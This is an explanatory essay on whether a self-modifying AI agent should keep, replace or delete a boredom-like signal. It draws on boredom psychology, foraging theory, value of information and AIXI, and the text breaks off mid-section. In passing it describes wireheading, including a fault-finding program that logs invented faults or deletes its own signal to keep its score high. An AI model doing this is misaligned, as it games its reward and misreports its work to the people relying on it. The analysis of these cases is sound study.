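# Should self-modifying agents keep a functional analogue of boredom?

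## What a boredom signal is, and what it means to be able to edit one

Boredom pushes people out of activities that no longer reward them or teach them anything. Designers can give an artificial agent an internal signal that does the same job. An agent that can edit its own code could then turn that signal down, redirect it or remove it, which people mostly cannot do with boredom. Whether it should is a question in the theory of agents that draws on psychology, the philosophy of value and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

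Suppose a program that looks for faults in other software finds eleven in one module on Monday, two more on Tuesday, and none on Wednesday. On Thursday it is running much the same tests again. Its designers foresaw this and included a few lines of code that lower the score of its current task when it stops finding faults. Eventually another module scores higher, and the program moves on. This drop in score is a boredom signal. But the program can also rewrite its own code, including those lines. It can follow the signal and switch modules, or delete the signal and continue the same tests without the penalty.

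Those lines implement a boredom signal, an internal state that makes the agent less inclined to continue its current activity when that activity stops yielding reward or learning. The term applies whether or not the agent feels anything.

### What the signal does, and when

This definition is based on what the signal does, and we often talk about computers in the same way. As The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* points out, a laptop's "memory" is its capacity to store information and retrieve it later, and nobody who uses the word supposes that the laptop experiences remembering. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou treats boredom the same way in *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*. Just as a chair is a thing for sitting on, whether it is metal or marble, boredom is whatever plays a certain part in regulating how an agent engages with its situation, so it could occur in animals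 and even in machines. Elpidorou asks any such account to specify what triggers the state, what effects it has, and how the trigger leads to those effects.

Falling reward can trigger a boredom signal, as when the agent finds fewer faults in the module. So can a lack of learning, when the agent's predictions have stopped improving, or repetition of the same actions and observations, regardless of their results. Designers have to choose which of these triggers the signal. A task that gives high reward every time but holds no surprises will trigger a signal based on learning but not one based on falling reward.

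*Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024) describes noise in terms of entropy, the mathematical measure of how unpredictable a message is. One letter repeated twenty times has low entropy, and a receiver learns little from it. Random noise has high entropy, but a receiver who cannot decode it learns nothing from it either, so on this account both should be boring. A boredom signal based only on the size of the agent's prediction errors would turn on for the repeated letter but never for the noise, because the errors there never shrink. A signal based on learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve, turns on for both.

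A boredom signal lowers the value an agent places on its current activity. According to *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* (Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues, 2022), boredom also makes people more sensitive to rewards in general, which makes the alternatives look better. An artificial agent usually searches more widely instead, by making more random attempts or opening modules it has never used. The signal does not select the next activity; Elpidorou expresses its content as the imperative "Do something else!"

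A boredom signal also has to stop once the agent finds something worth doing. *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, by Trudel, Risko and colleagues, describes a feedback loop in which a person's boredom vanishes once they find such an activity and engage again. A constant penalty would give the agent no reason to switch activities, because it would lower every option equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

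An agent can have a boredom signal without feeling anything. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) builds boredom out of two predictive models. One predicts what will follow from a given action. The other predicts what comes next without information about the action, and with practice its predictions move closer to the first model's. The agent's reward is the amount by which the gap between the two has just shrunk. When an outcome has become familiar, the gap stops shrinking, the reward stops, and the agent does better by trying other actions.

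Some would not call that boredom. Trudel and colleagues define boredom as a feeling, and by that standard a subtraction inside a program is at best a stand-in. Elpidorou thinks some autonomous AI systems could be bored in future, since any system that can implement boredom's function qualifies, according to *Philosophy of the blasé* (2025), a University of Louisville article on his research. The phrase "functional analogue of boredom" is neutral between these views. The fault-finder's choice doesn't depend on which view is right, because deleting those lines changes where the program spends its time in the same way on either view.

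### Curiosity, satiation and fatigue

Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. A hungry person will eat nearly anything, while an appetite is for something in particular. Boredom drives an agent away from a source that offers little new information, even if the agent doesn't know what other sources offer. Curiosity draws it towards a specific gap in its knowledge, so it needs at least a rough estimate of what is missing. A boredom signal makes the fault-finder leave the exhausted module, while a curiosity signal sends it to the module whose crash report it cannot explain.

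An agent could have either signal without the other, and Seiler and Dan predict that the results would differ: much boredom and little curiosity should give wide, patchy knowledge, and the reverse should give dense knowledge of a few topics. (Their vocabulary can trip up a reader from computer science. They link curiosity with exploitation, meaning the exploitation of a chosen source of information, whereas in machine learning a curiosity reward is a standard device for exploration.)

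Satiation is the fall in the value of a particular reward as an agent consumes it. For example, the fifth pancake is worth less than the first. Satiation usually passes with time, and it doesn't depend on whether there is anything left to learn. A cook can be full of pancakes without being bored of making them, or the reverse. But the two concepts overlap. Yu and colleagues model boredom on satiation, so that knowledge the agent has already absorbed lowers the value of more of the same. Ergonomists use "mental satiation" for something most people would call boredom. *Mental satiation*, a glossary entry in which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces an international standard on mental workload, defines the term as an agitated rejection of a repetitive task, with a sense of "not getting anywhere".

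Fatigue is easier to tell apart from boredom. The same standard, as given in ERA's *Mental fatigue*, defines it as a temporary impairment that depends on how hard and how long the person has been working. States that come from too little variety, by contrast, disappear quickly after a change of task or surroundings, according to ERA's *Fatigue-like states*. A rough test is therefore to switch the task and see whether the state lifts.

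Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) model the contrast between fatigue and boredom computationally in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*. They treat both states as signals of an opportunity cost, the value an agent forgoes by continuing its current activity. Fatigue signals the value of pausing to process information the agent already has, and boredom signals the value of gathering more. A fault-finding agent with a week of unprocessed crash logs therefore has reason to pause, but once it has processed them all and can predict every test result, it has reason to look for new information elsewhere.

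### Exploration, reward and the two kinds of value

Exploration means trying options whose worth is uncertain, and exploitation means using the best option known so far. Choosing a restaurant involves a tradeoff between them, because eating at the reliable place means passing up a chance to learn about the new one.

Agrawal and colleagues give a small numerical case. One option always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each round, with equal chances. Suppose an agent keeps taking the steady option. After one round the wandering option cannot have passed 1, so there is no point in looking. After a hundred rounds its expected value is still 0, but it has had time to drift a long way, and the chance that it now stands above 1 is about 46 per cent. An agent that looks and finds it low takes one bad round and goes back. An agent that looks and finds it at 12 can switch and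 profit for many rounds. The worth of an action therefore has two parts:

total worth = Q + VOI

Here Q is the reward the agent expects from the action given what it knows now, and VOI is the value that learning from the action adds to later decisions. The full value of information is that gain minus whatever is given up to get it. In this case, the agent gives up a round's reward, which is already reflected in the lower Q. Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom tracks VOI, rising as the agent has less to learn from the current task and the alternatives grow more uncertain.

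A reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, such as one point for each fault it reports. Learning adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. A utility function assigns a number to each possible whole history according to how good that history is by the agent's standards. A history can have high reward but low utility. For example, a program that reports one fault under ten names collects ten points, but a utility function based on how sound the software ends up would rank that history low.

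A boredom signal is normally a negative intrinsic reward, meaning one the agent generates for itself. But a designer could also write a preference against monotony into the utility function, so that repetitive histories rank lower regardless of what they produce.

That would turn variety from an instrumental value into a terminal one. People value a bus ticket instrumentally, for where it gets them, and the company of friends terminally, at least partly for its own sake. An instrumental value can also become terminal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that this happened with novelty. Humans evolved a taste for novelty because it made them explore, and a taste for sex because it led to children, but they now want both for their own sake. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, contrasts this with a paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose utility function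 counts only paperclips. It would do research for as long as that helped it make more paperclips, and then use the best method it had found repeatedly. If such an agent had a boredom signal, it would value the signal only for the extra paperclips.

### What there is to edit

A self-modifying agent is one that can change its own policy, drives or utility function. A drive is any standing internal signal that shapes what the agent pursues. Formal models of such agents differ on which of these the agent can change. In *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, Elpidorou lists the parts that a thermostat or any similar system needs: a desired range, a sensor, a comparator that measures the difference between the sensor's reading and that range, and effectors that act on the difference. An agent with access to all four parts can make four kinds of edit.

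The mildest edit is to the signal's **strength**. The fault-finder could cut the penalty to a tenth of its size, so that the program stays with an unproductive module for much longer before leaving.

It could change the **trigger** instead, by making it respond to learning rather than reward, or by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold raises a worry that Elpidorou discusses, the dark-room problem. A system that only tries to close the gap between the engagement it expects and the engagement it gets could succeed by expecting nothing and sitting in a dark room. He replies that these expectations are really desires, and that nobody can lower them without coming to want less. This is a fair answer for people, who find it hard to want less at will, but an agent that can rewrite its desires may only need to change one line of code.

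A third edit changes the signal's **scope**, or which things it applies to. Yudkowsky observes that nobody would want to get bored with breathing or with revising beliefs in light of evidence. He also imagines a conscious chess program that becomes able to see its own workings and realizes that every game, however new it seemed, ran the same routine. A self-editing mind could reasonably exempt such things from boredom. Yudkowsky would exempt the lowest and highest levels of activity and keep boredom for the levels in between, where there is still something new to learn.

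Last, the agent could remove the signal and either leave nothing in its place or replace it with an explicit calculation. Setting the signal's strength to zero would have the same effect on behaviour as removing it, but the mechanism would remain and could be switched back on.

Any of these edits could become wireheading, which means raising the signal that measures success without achieving the success it is meant to measure. The name refers to a wire feeding current straight into the brain's reward centres. A fault-finder that writes invented faults into its own log is wireheading. Deleting the boredom signal is harder to classify because it depends on the program's reason. If the program deletes the signal because the penalty keeps pulling it away from a module that really does hold more faults, it is correcting a bad signal, but if it does so to keep its internal score high while faults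 go unfound, it is wireheading.

Goal stability is the persistence of an agent's final goals through learning and self-modification. Whether a boredom signal threatens it depends on what the signal applies to. The signal can move a fault-finding program off one module without changing its goal, but if it also applied to fault-finding itself, the program would eventually pursue something else and might then edit itself to suit the new pursuit.

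There are four positions on what the fault-finder should do with its few lines of code. The first is to keep them as a tool, because an agent with limited time and computing power needs a prompt to move on that takes little computation. The second is to replace them with a direct calculation of the value of information. These two positions differ largely over whether the agent has the resources for that calculation. The third is to keep the signal even where calculation works better, on the ground that variety is worth having for its own sake, which raises the question of whose values decide that. The fourth is to turn the signal down or remove it, which looks most attractive where the work is repetitive and has to be done anyway. Some of the disagreement is about facts: how well such signals work in the agents that have them, and what an agent free to edit its drives would do to this one.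 The rest is about whether boredom protects an agent from wireheading or gives it a motive to start, and whether a signal can loosen an agent's attachment to activities without changing its goals.

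## The case for keeping it as a tool that limited agents need

By Thursday the fault-finder knows its current module well and the others hardly at all. It can only learn whether another module is better by opening it, which leaves less time for finding faults. Estimating beforehand what each module holds would also take time, and the estimates would be poor because the agent hasn't looked yet. A boredom signal avoids most of this work because it needs only a record of how the current activity has been going, which the agent already has.

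Psychologists who study boredom in people have made much the same argument. Several compare boredom to pain, which is unpleasant but makes people take their hand off a hot stove. Someone who never got bored would keep doing things long after they stopped being worth the time. Ecologists have worked out how long an animal should look for food in one place before moving on, and their answer shows what a boredom signal has to get right.

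### When to leave the bush

Suppose a bird feeds on berry bushes that are nine minutes' flight apart. It takes the easy berries first, so it picks quickly at the start and then more and more slowly. After t minutes on a bush, it has picked this many berries:

100 × t / (t + 4)

That comes to 20 berries after one minute, 50 after four and 75 after twelve. The bush never runs out, so a bird that waited for it to empty would never leave.

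The ecologist Eric Charnov published the general solution, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. A forager gets the most food per minute in the long run if it leaves each patch when its current rate of return there has fallen to the average rate for the whole environment, with travel time included in the average. For the bird, the numbers look like this:

| Minutes on each bush | Berries picked | Current rate per minute | Average per minute, flight included |
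|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 43 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 75 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 80 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The bird achieves its highest average, 4 berries a minute, by leaving after six minutes, when its current rate has dropped to exactly 4. The average peaks there for the same reason that a student's average peaks when the next mark would equal it, since a higher mark would raise the average and a lower one would reduce it. When the bird leaves, 40 of the 100 berries are still on the bush, but another minute there would yield only between three and four, less than the 4 a minute it can average by moving on.

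Leaving too early also lowers the bird's average. A bird that always leaves after three minutes does exactly as badly as one that always stays for twelve. The best time to leave depends on the surroundings as well as the bush. If the bushes were one minute apart, the bird should leave after only two minutes, having eaten a third of the berries, and would average about 11 berries a minute.

To apply the theorem directly, the bird would need to know the formula for the bush and the distance to the next one. But it can do nearly as well by tracking its picking rate over the last minute or so and its average rate over a longer period, counting minutes in the air as zero. Its boredom signal is the average minus the current rate, and it leaves when the signal becomes positive.

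Suppose the bird starts with a bad estimate and thinks the average is 2 berries a minute. It stays on the first bush for about ten minutes, until its rate drops to 2, and collects 72 berries in 19 minutes including the flight, or about 3.75 a minute. If it takes this as its new average, it leaves the next bush after a little over six minutes and gets almost exactly 4 a minute. After two bushes it is doing about as well as it can, without having estimated a distance or a curve. Starting too high also works. A bird that expects 8 a minute leaves the first bush after three minutes and averages 3.6, then averages almost 4 on the second.

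The same arithmetic applies to the fault-finder. Suppose it takes a day to open a new module and learn its layout, and the other modules are similar to this one. Leaving on Monday night would have given it 11 faults in two days, or 5.5 a day. Leaving on Tuesday night gives 13 in three days, or 4.3 a day, and leaving on Wednesday night gives 3.3. It should have left on Monday night, even though it was still finding faults quickly. A signal that turns on only when the faults stop therefore comes too late. One that compared Tuesday's two faults with the long-run average would have moved the program on by Tuesday night.

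The shortcut has weaknesses. Because berries grow in clumps, a bird that reacts to a single bad minute will leave good bushes, while one that averages over a long period will be slow to notice a bad bush. The theorem also assumes that returns fall the longer the forager stays and that future patches resemble past ones. Neither assumption is always true of what people or programs spend their time on.

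### What boredom responds to

Psychologists who agree on the purpose of boredom still disagree about what triggers it, and a designer would have to know the trigger to copy boredom.

*On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) starts from the idea that emotions reflect how a person's goals are going. People are happy when they reach a goal, angry when something blocks one they might still reach, anxious when one is under threat and sad when they have lost one. All these emotions fade, even if the situation stays the same. By then, the person is no longer succeeding or failing at the same rate, so they have less to gain from persisting. Boredom then sets in and prompts them to take up something else. For example, a couple may enjoy lounging about on their honeymoon at first, but eventually they tire of it and start thinking about work.

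This account distinguishes boredom from anger and apathy. A driver who hits a traffic jam on the way to a meeting is angry because a specific obstacle blocks a specific goal. After an hour the anger gives way to boredom, and the driver stares at a wrecked car just for a change. Apathy lacks this urge for change. An apathetic person in an unhappy relationship thinks it is hopeless and does nothing, while a bored one tries to liven it up or looks for someone else.

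In opportunity-cost theories, how a task feels depends on what else the person could be doing. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban and Myers (2013) argue that the mental processes people use to control their attention and plan can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them on one task has an opportunity cost. They think that the feeling of mental effort comes from weighing this cost against the task's benefits, and that it leads people to put less into what they are doing. A forum summary, *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, extends the theory to boredom, which should then depend on how rewarding the other available tasks seem. The same spreadsheet should therefore be more boring on a sunny day than on a wet one, which the fading of emotion would not predict.

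This account is close to the marginal value theorem, since both compare the current activity with what is available elsewhere. But it doesn't easily explain why people get very bored in a waiting room with no magazines, window or phone signal. Nothing better is available there, so there is almost no opportunity cost.

In 2012 the psychologist John Eastwood and colleagues defined boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity" and traced it to a failure of attention. Their theory easily explains boredom in an empty waiting room, where there is nothing to attend to. Attention can also fail when a task is too hard, as Wolff, Bieleke and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise*. A slow run can bore a fit runner, and trying to dunk a basketball can bore someone who can't jump nearly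 high enough.

Bench and Lench suspect that this theory may have cause and effect the wrong way round, and that boredom comes first and the mind then wanders in search of a new goal. They accept that the evidence doesn't settle the order. The order matters to the design of a boredom signal. If failing attention causes boredom, then boredom shows that the agent can't engage with the task, not that the task isn't worth doing. A student may find a valuable lecture boring because it is over their head.

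Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson's 2018 theory of boredom combines attention with meaning. A person can get bored because they can't keep their mind on a task or because it seems pointless to them. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes these as two independent factors. The two causes call for different remedies, because making a pointless task harder may hold someone's attention but won't make the task meaningful.

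Elpidorou's view of boredom as a regulator is compatible with all of these theories because it doesn't specify how the mind measures a shortfall in engagement. The mind could use fading emotion, better alternatives, wandering attention, lost meaning, or some combination of these.

These candidates differ widely in how much an agent has to know. It can monitor its own attention, or how fast its results are declining, without knowing anything about the rest of the world. To measure opportunity cost, it must value alternatives it may never have tried, and to judge meaning it needs some grasp of what the task is for. The case for a signal that takes little computation is therefore strongest for the simplest versions. The bird's method suggests a compromise, because its long-run average substitutes for alternatives it hasn't examined. It might also explain why people get bored in a waiting room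 with nothing better to do, if they are comparing it with their usual day. This is a conjecture, but it would preserve much of the opportunity-cost theory.

### What people will do to escape it

The experiment people tend to cite for the power of boredom is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Challenges of the disengaged mind*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In one of their eleven studies, participants first tried a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the shock. Of the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. The researchers left one man, who pressed it 190 times, out of their averages.

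Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer pain. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, disagreed after examining the same data. Most of the 42 participants never shocked themselves, and only 17 per cent did so more than twice. On average, participants rated the thinking period as somewhat enjoyable. When the experimenters asked the 18 who had shocked themselves why, 14 mentioned some kind of curiosity about the shock and four mentioned boredom. In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) said they had initially expected people to enjoy thinking, and that the data had surprised them.

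Later experiments support Fox and colleagues. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with 254 people in all, setting the shock at a level each person found slightly painful. They reasoned that someone who only wants a distraction should pick the mildest shock. In the first experiment, with four strengths of shock, 62 of 70 people shocked themselves, and most of them tried every button. In the third, one button gave no shock, and 30 of 34 people still shocked themselves, though they chose mild shocks more often than strong ones. In the fourth, helping people to think pleasant thoughts did not significantly change how many pressed the button.

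The timing also suggests that boredom wasn't the main cause. People waited an average of 47 seconds before their first press in the third experiment and 29 seconds in the fourth, and they pressed most in the first few minutes. If boredom were the main cause, they should have pressed more often as the session went on.

Eder and colleagues favour curiosity, but their direct evidence for it is weak. In the second experiment they let people try every shock beforehand, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity, and the share who shocked themselves fell from 62 of 70 to 47 of 59. They report this fall as significant, but an ordinary comparison of the two samples gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.08, so it could easily be chance. Eder also concedes, in PsyPost's *People shock themselves to avoid thinking* (2022), that the design was not a fair test of curiosity.

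Experiments that vary boredom directly are more informative. Jarrett (2016) describes one in *Is monotony worse than melancholy?*, in which Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues at Maastricht University split 69 people into three groups. For an hour, one group watched a sad film about a girl who needed a bone marrow transplant, another watched a documentary about the memory researcher Eric Kandel, and the third watched the same 83 seconds of that documentary over and over. Everyone could give themselves electric shocks of any strength up to a safe limit.

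The bored group gave themselves more and stronger shocks than the documentary group, but the sad group did not. Sadness is also unpleasant, so people seem to have been trying to break the monotony and not just to feel better. The effect was much larger in people with a history of self-harm, who averaged more than 20 shocks in the boredom group and fewer than two in the documentary group. The sample was small, though, and the shocks were the only distraction in the room.

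*Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom* describes a similar comparison in which each person watched both the full documentary and the repeated clip, in separate sessions. When bored, people ate more M&Ms if they had a bowl beside them, and gave themselves more shocks if they had a shock machine instead. A drive to get away from monotony explains both results, while a desire for something nice would explain only the eating.

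Boredom can also lead people to seek unpleasant things when pleasant ones are available. Bieleke and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which Bench and Lench showed people several minutes of pleasant or unpleasant pictures. People preferred to see pleasant pictures after the unpleasant ones, and unpleasant pictures after the pleasant ones.

Seiler and colleagues measured this avoidance of monotony more precisely, and without the shocks. Their participants chose repeatedly between two buttons, neither of which offered a reward. In the basic version, one button always showed the same picture of an everyday object, while the other showed pictures from a set of 449. Within a few dozen choices, people were avoiding the repetitive button about 80 per cent of the time. Two laboratory groups, of 49 and 53 people, showed this preference, and so did an online group of 40, though less strongly.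 Spoken words worked as well as pictures. People who reported more boredom avoided the repetitive button more, but the correlation was only 0.32, so differences in reported boredom account for about a tenth of the variation in behaviour.

Another 148 people chose between libraries of various sizes. In information theory, a library of 64 equally likely pictures has an entropy of six bits, a library of eight has three bits, and a single picture has none. The difference between 64 pictures and eight is therefore three bits, the same as between eight and one. Yet people preferred variety much more strongly when choosing between eight pictures and one. In a run of a hundred choices, they saw only part of the 64-picture library, and the entropy of the pictures they had actually seen predicted their choices.

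This is encouraging for the idea of a signal that takes little computation, because a running tally of recent repetition takes almost none. But people chose variety even though the pictures were of no use to them, and it didn't help them much. The signal steered them well enough between their two options, but neither was worth choosing, and average boredom rose from 35 to 91 on a scale of 100 over the session, whichever button people favoured.

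### How it goes wrong

A boredom signal is only as reliable as the comparison behind it, and that comparison is easy to distort. Bench and Lench describe an experiment in which people worked on the same task for 20 minutes in front of a clock rigged to show that either 10 or 30 minutes had passed. Those who saw the slow clock reported more boredom. They seem to have noticed that time was passing slowly and concluded that the task was dull.

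The signal can also occur when it is important to stay on a task. In vigilance studies, people watch for a rare event for about 90 minutes, as a radar operator does. Bench and Lench report that boredom rises and performance drops over the session. Nearly all of those minutes are uneventful, so a signal that tracks recent results assigns them no value, even though the work is done for the one minute when something appears on the screen. Wolff and colleagues describe a milder form of the same problem in exercise, where the benefits build up so slowly that people lose faith in them.

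Someone who sticks with a boring task has to keep overriding the urge to leave. Wolff and colleagues cite research in which an easy but boring task left people feeling more tired than a demanding one. So even if a boredom signal takes little computation, it may still be tiring for people to have. A program might not have this problem, since ignoring the signal doesn't have to tire it.

The most direct evidence against trusting boredom comes from online video. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, Tam and Inzlicht ran seven experiments, six of them preregistered, with 1,223 people in 2024. They studied "digital switching", which means skipping between videos or fast-forwarding through them. In one experiment, described in the Sun Journal, people watched a single video for ten minutes and also watched a set of short videos they could switch between. They expected the freedom to switch to make them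 less bored, but it made them more bored. They also found the viewing less satisfying, less engaging and less meaningful, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research shows digital switching to avoid boredom often backfires*.

If a video's returns fell from the start, as they do on a berry bush, the marginal value theorem would support switching early, because the next video is only a fraction of a second away. But many videos begin slowly and get better once the viewer is absorbed in them, so someone who leaves at the first dull stretch never reaches the good part. This fits the explanation in The Psychologist that switching disturbs people's attention and stops them from becoming immersed.

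A change in expectations may be making things worse. PsyPost reports that people who started with the switching condition seemed to want more stimulation afterwards, so an uninterrupted video felt dull by comparison. In the bird's terms, their long-run average had gone up. The bird's average corrects itself, because a bird that leaves too early collects fewer berries and soon expects less. But if each new video gives viewers a small burst of novelty, their average could stay high no matter how little they enjoy the session as a whole. The method would then be working as designed, but with a measure of reward that no longer matches what they wanted.

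Boredom can also lead people to hurt others. Across nine studies, Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, found a link between boredom and sadism, which they define as harming others for pleasure. In two of the experiments, which Medical Xpress (2022) describes, online volunteers could add to or deduct from another participant's payment, and the more bored they were, the more likely they were to deduct. A search for excitement and novelty helped explain the effect. In a follow-up with 1,038 pupils aged 10 to 18, *I enjoy hurting my classmates*, Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.36 between being bored at school and sadistic behaviour there. The school correlation doesn't establish cause, since a pupil who enjoys cruelty may also find lessons dull, but the experiments suggest that boredom contributes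 to cruelty.

The effect depended heavily on what else people could do. When they had no other way to relieve their boredom, boredom increased sadistic behaviour even in those with little taste for it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that boredom makes people cruel in any deep sense. They wanted something to happen, and cruelty was the only option available. In the shock studies, too, the machine was the only source of stimulation in the room.

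Survey evidence also supports this. Bieleke and colleagues asked 636 people how strongly they try to avoid or escape boredom and what they do when they are bored. People with a stronger urge to escape reported more harmful responses but also more useful ones, while those who were often bored reported more harmful responses and fewer useful ones. These are correlations from questionnaires, and people who get bored often also tend to have poor self-control, which could account for much of the difference. Still, wanting to escape boredom does not seem harmful in itself, and the harm depends more on what people do to escape it.

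So the human evidence supports keeping a boredom signal to decide when to leave a task, provided that something else decides what to do next. For the fault-finder, that could be a curiosity signal, a list of unexamined modules or a simple rule about what it may touch. Without one of these, the result depends on which other actions are available. The penalty on the current module is useful if it leads the fault-finder to examine another module, but if the only other action it has permission to take is deleting old test records, the penalty makes deletion its top-ranked option, even though there is no more reason to delete them than before.

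## The case for replacing it with explicit calculation

A boredom signal makes the fault-finder leave a module based on its results there so far. The fault-finder could instead estimate the gain from opening another module and move on whenever that exceeds the cost of a day's search. An agent that can do this well doesn't seem to need the boredom signal too, and might as well delete it.

### Paperclips and basic drives

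Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes a paperclip maximiser that explores without being bored. He expects it to put most of its resources into looking for better methods at first, then shift them to production as the search yields smaller improvements. It may not need to explore by trial at all if abstract reasoning finds better methods using fewer resources.

Every rational agent has to trade exploration off against exploitation, but Yudkowsky warns against inferring that every rational agent will sometimes get bored. Boredom is only one way of handling the tradeoff, and he doesn't think it is the most efficient.

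In a later forum discussion, a commenter replied that boredom is bound to be "one of the basic AI drives". These are aims, such as getting energy and raw materials, that almost any agent will adopt because they help with whatever else it wants. Getting stuck on one activity defeats nearly any goal, so an agent that simply maximises its utility function should learn to avoid it without help from its designers. The commenter wrote that a gold-mining agent would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging.

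Yudkowsky and the commenter partly mean different things by "boredom". The gold-mining agent and the paperclip maximiser both explore for as long as exploring helps, then repeat what works. The commenter calls this boredom because it serves the same function. Yudkowsky means the human taste for novelty, which would remain after exploring had stopped helping. A capable agent does need some way to avoid getting stuck, as the commenter says, but Yudkowsky is right that it needn't like novelty. Neither claim implies that the agent needs a dedicated signal.

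An experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, suggests that an agent may not need a separate reward for exploring. They trained a language model to choose among three slot machines and rewarded it only for payouts, with no bonus for trying new things. When the machines kept the same odds for 30 rounds on average, the model scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best machine. A standard method that sometimes picks at random scored 0.50. The model's score fell to about zero when the odds lasted only one round on average, or when the model could remember only a few rounds. This makes sense, because an agent can't benefit from information it can't use later. But the training data came from randomly chosen actions, so the model learned from exploration that the researchers had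 supplied.

### What one day's trial is worth

Suppose the fault-finder reliably finds 4 faults a day in one module, because programmers keep adding code to it. It has never searched a second module, which has a 1 in 10 chance of yielding 10 faults a day and otherwise yields none. One day of searching is enough to find out which.

On average, the new module yields 1 fault on the first day, so the trial costs 3 faults. If the module turns out to be rich, the program gains 6 extra faults on every later day. The chance of that is 1 in 10, so the average gain is 0.6 faults per later day. With N days left, including today:

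net value of one trial = 0.6 × (N − 1) − 3

| Days left | Faults if it stays | Average faults if it tries the new module once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 10.2 | −1.8 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 42.4 | +2.4 |
| 30 | 120 | 134.4 | +14.4 |

The odds are the same in every row. Looking is well worth it with thirty days left but not with three, only because the program has more time to use what it learns.

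If there are plenty of unopened modules with the same independent odds, the program should open a new one each day until it finds a rich one or has six days left. Starting with 30 days, it can make up to 24 attempts, which give it a 92 per cent chance of finding a rich module. It finds about 214 faults on average, compared with 120 if it stays where it is.

The program may also lower its estimate of the odds as it explores, since several empty modules in a row might indicate that rich ones are rarer than it had assumed. With 30 days left, a single trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 2 per cent, but with three days left the chance has to be above 18 per cent. So the program should stop exploring when it has found the best it can expect to find, when too little time remains, or when its estimate of the alternatives has fallen too far. How long it has been doing the same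 thing doesn't matter in itself.

A boredom signal would do worse here. On a steady module, a signal like the bird's would never turn on, and the program would spend all 30 days there even though another module might be far better. A signal based on learning progress would turn on, but it would be just as strong with three days left as with thirty. Signals can also turn on when an agent should stick with its current strategy. Another commenter in the forum discussion gave the example of a professional poker player who has to keep using the best known strategy through a year-long losing streak. A signal triggered by falling rewards would push the player to abandon it.

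Decision theorists have studied the value of information since the 1960s, according to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024). The mathematician John Gittins solved a version of the problem of choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, in which there is no deadline and each day's reward counts for a fixed fraction of the previous day's. His method gives each option a number, now called the Gittins index. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, describes the index as combining the option's expected payoff with the value of the information from trying it. The agent calculates each index separately and picks the option with the highest. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) explains that when the alternative is a sure payoff, the agent experiments only while the index is above that payoff.

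For the unopened module, the index is 1 / (1 − 0.9γ), where γ is the discount factor. An impatient agent with γ = 0.5 gets an index of 1.8 and stays with its 4 faults a day. An agent with γ = 0.9 gets 5.3 and opens the module. The module yields 1 fault a day on average in both cases, so the amount by which the index exceeds 1 is the value of finding out what the module yields.

### An ideal agent that never looks

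AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the most complete form of this kind of calculation. It is a mathematical definition of an agent, and nobody can run it exactly. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a starting probability, much higher for worlds that short programs can describe, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total future reward across all the worlds that are still possible, with later rewards counting for less.

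This definition has no boredom signal or exploration bonus. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI doesn't need one, because an action that usefully reduces its uncertainty already has a high expected reward. Once AIXI is certain enough about its environment, it stops exploring.

Unfortunately, AIXI may also never try an alternative at all if it starts with the wrong probabilities, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They call their example the dogmatic prior.

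A dogmatic prior can be built around any policy that a computer could follow and that earns some reward, such as running Thursday's tests forever. The prior gives about 99 per cent of the starting probability to a world that looks completely ordinary while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever after its first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. All the ordinary possibilities share the remaining 1 per cent or so.

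Rewards range from 0 to 1. Suppose the tests earn 0.05 on average and another module would earn 0.9. Staying is worth 0.05 whether or not hell exists. Leaving has a 99 per cent chance of earning nothing and a 1 per cent chance of earning 0.9, which averages about 0.009, so the agent stays.

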